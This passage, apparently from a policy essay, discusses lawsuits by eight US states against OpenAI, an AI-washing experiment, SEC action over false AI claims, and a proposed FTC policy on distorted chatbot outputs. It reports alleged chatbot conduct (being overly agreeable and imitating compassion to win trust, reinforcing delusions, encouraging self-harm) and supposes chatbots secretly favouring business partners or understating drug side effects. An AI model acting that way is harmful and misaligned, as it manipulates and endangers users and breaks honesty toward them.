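The other dispute is already in court. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

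OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company pointed to its parental controls and break reminders and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

The suits allege that a friendly manner is part of the deception, along with explicit statements about safety. Deception through manner will probably be harder to prove, because a court can check a written safety claim against test results but needs evidence of what a friendly tone led users to believe. Experiments on warmth and flattery could help the states, though most were done on other companies' models or older versions of ChatGPT.

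### Does the market punish false claims?

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested how people react when they learn whether a company's claim about using AI was true. In the study, 401 Americans imagined choosing a fictional health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In the scenario, they later fell ill, got less cover than they expected, and learned whether the insurer had used AI to calculate it. They then rated the insurer from 1 to 7.

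| | Company used AI | Company didn't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It had claimed to use AI | 2.49 (honest) | 2.44 (false boast) |
| It had claimed not to use AI | 2.12 (false denial) | 3.39 (honest) |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found that among companies that claimed to use AI, those that lied scored almost the same as those that told the truth. Among companies that claimed not to use AI, those that lied scored 1.27 points lower. The paper concludes that companies face a large penalty for falsely denying AI use but none for falsely claiming it, and finds that a feeling of betrayal explains the difference. It suggests that people have come to expect companies to boast about AI.

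A company deciding whether to lie faces a different comparison, between honest and false claims about the product it already has. An insurer that didn't use AI scored 3.39 if it said so and 2.44 if it falsely claimed to use it, a drop of 0.95 points. An insurer that did use AI lost only 0.37 points by denying it. Both comparisons are fair, but the second suggests that the market may punish false claims of AI use more than the paper implies, at least where customers would rather not deal with AI.

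That may be specific to health insurance. People who learned that no AI had decided their cover may have felt relieved as well as deceived, which would hide some of the penalty for boasting. Everyone in the study also got disappointing cover, so all the ratings were low and had little room to fall. Customers who like AI, or who buy a tool because it contains AI, might react differently.

The experimenters also told every participant the truth, while real customers often never find out. Investors may reward the claim in the meantime. *AI Washing* (Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the former chief executive of Nate, a shopping app, of raising money by claiming that AI completed users' purchases when contract workers were entering them by hand. It describes existing consumer and competition law as generally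 adequate but reports no major court precedent on such claims in the several jurisdictions it surveyed, and a vendor's main risk so far seems to be that somebody checks its claims.

### How far deception law should reach

Most American cases about AI marketing have concerned companies' claims about their products. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) also proposed treating some of a product's own answers as potentially deceptive. Under the draft policy, a company that distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving consumers, who expect objective and accurate answers. Complying with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act would not excuse the distortion, according to the draft as reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A company might avoid the problem by clearly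 disclosing that its model puts other objectives ahead of the user's.

The proposal has a reasonable starting point, since deception law has long covered implied claims and a seller implies that a product is fit for its purpose. A chatbot that secretly favoured its owner's business partners could mislead people without any false advertising.

Critics from different political camps nevertheless asked the FTC to drop or narrow it. Keith Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), objects that the agency identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that the US Constitution protects decisions about what a chatbot says. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". The free-market R Street Institute shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork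 of state AI laws, but its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) warns that Section 5 doesn't give the agency unlimited power to police speech. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that correcting a model's bias makes it less accurate. For instance, if a hiring tool underrates qualified women, correcting that makes its predictions more accurate.

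Much of the disagreement depends on what users believe a chatbot company has promised. The FTC's 1983 letter describes a case in which the agency dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because its staff had claimed, but not shown, that shoppers would assume Alaska Natives made them by hand. By that standard, the FTC would need evidence that users take "helpful" to mean "free of any editorial choices", and it may not find any.

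Distortion is also easier to prove on some subjects than on others. If a company secretly made its chatbot understate a drug's side effects, investigators could compare the answers with medical evidence. On a contested political question, the FTC would have to decide which answer was accurate before it could say that the company had distorted the chatbot's answer, and the agency's view might change with each administration. Even if finalized, the policy statement would carry less legal weight than a regulation. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, but still advises companies to review their AI tools and disclosures.

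The FTC can use its existing test for deception, without the new theory, against a vendor that breaks a specific promise about its answers. For example, the test applies if a shopping assistant's website says that it compares all brands impartially but its maker has trained it to prefer one.
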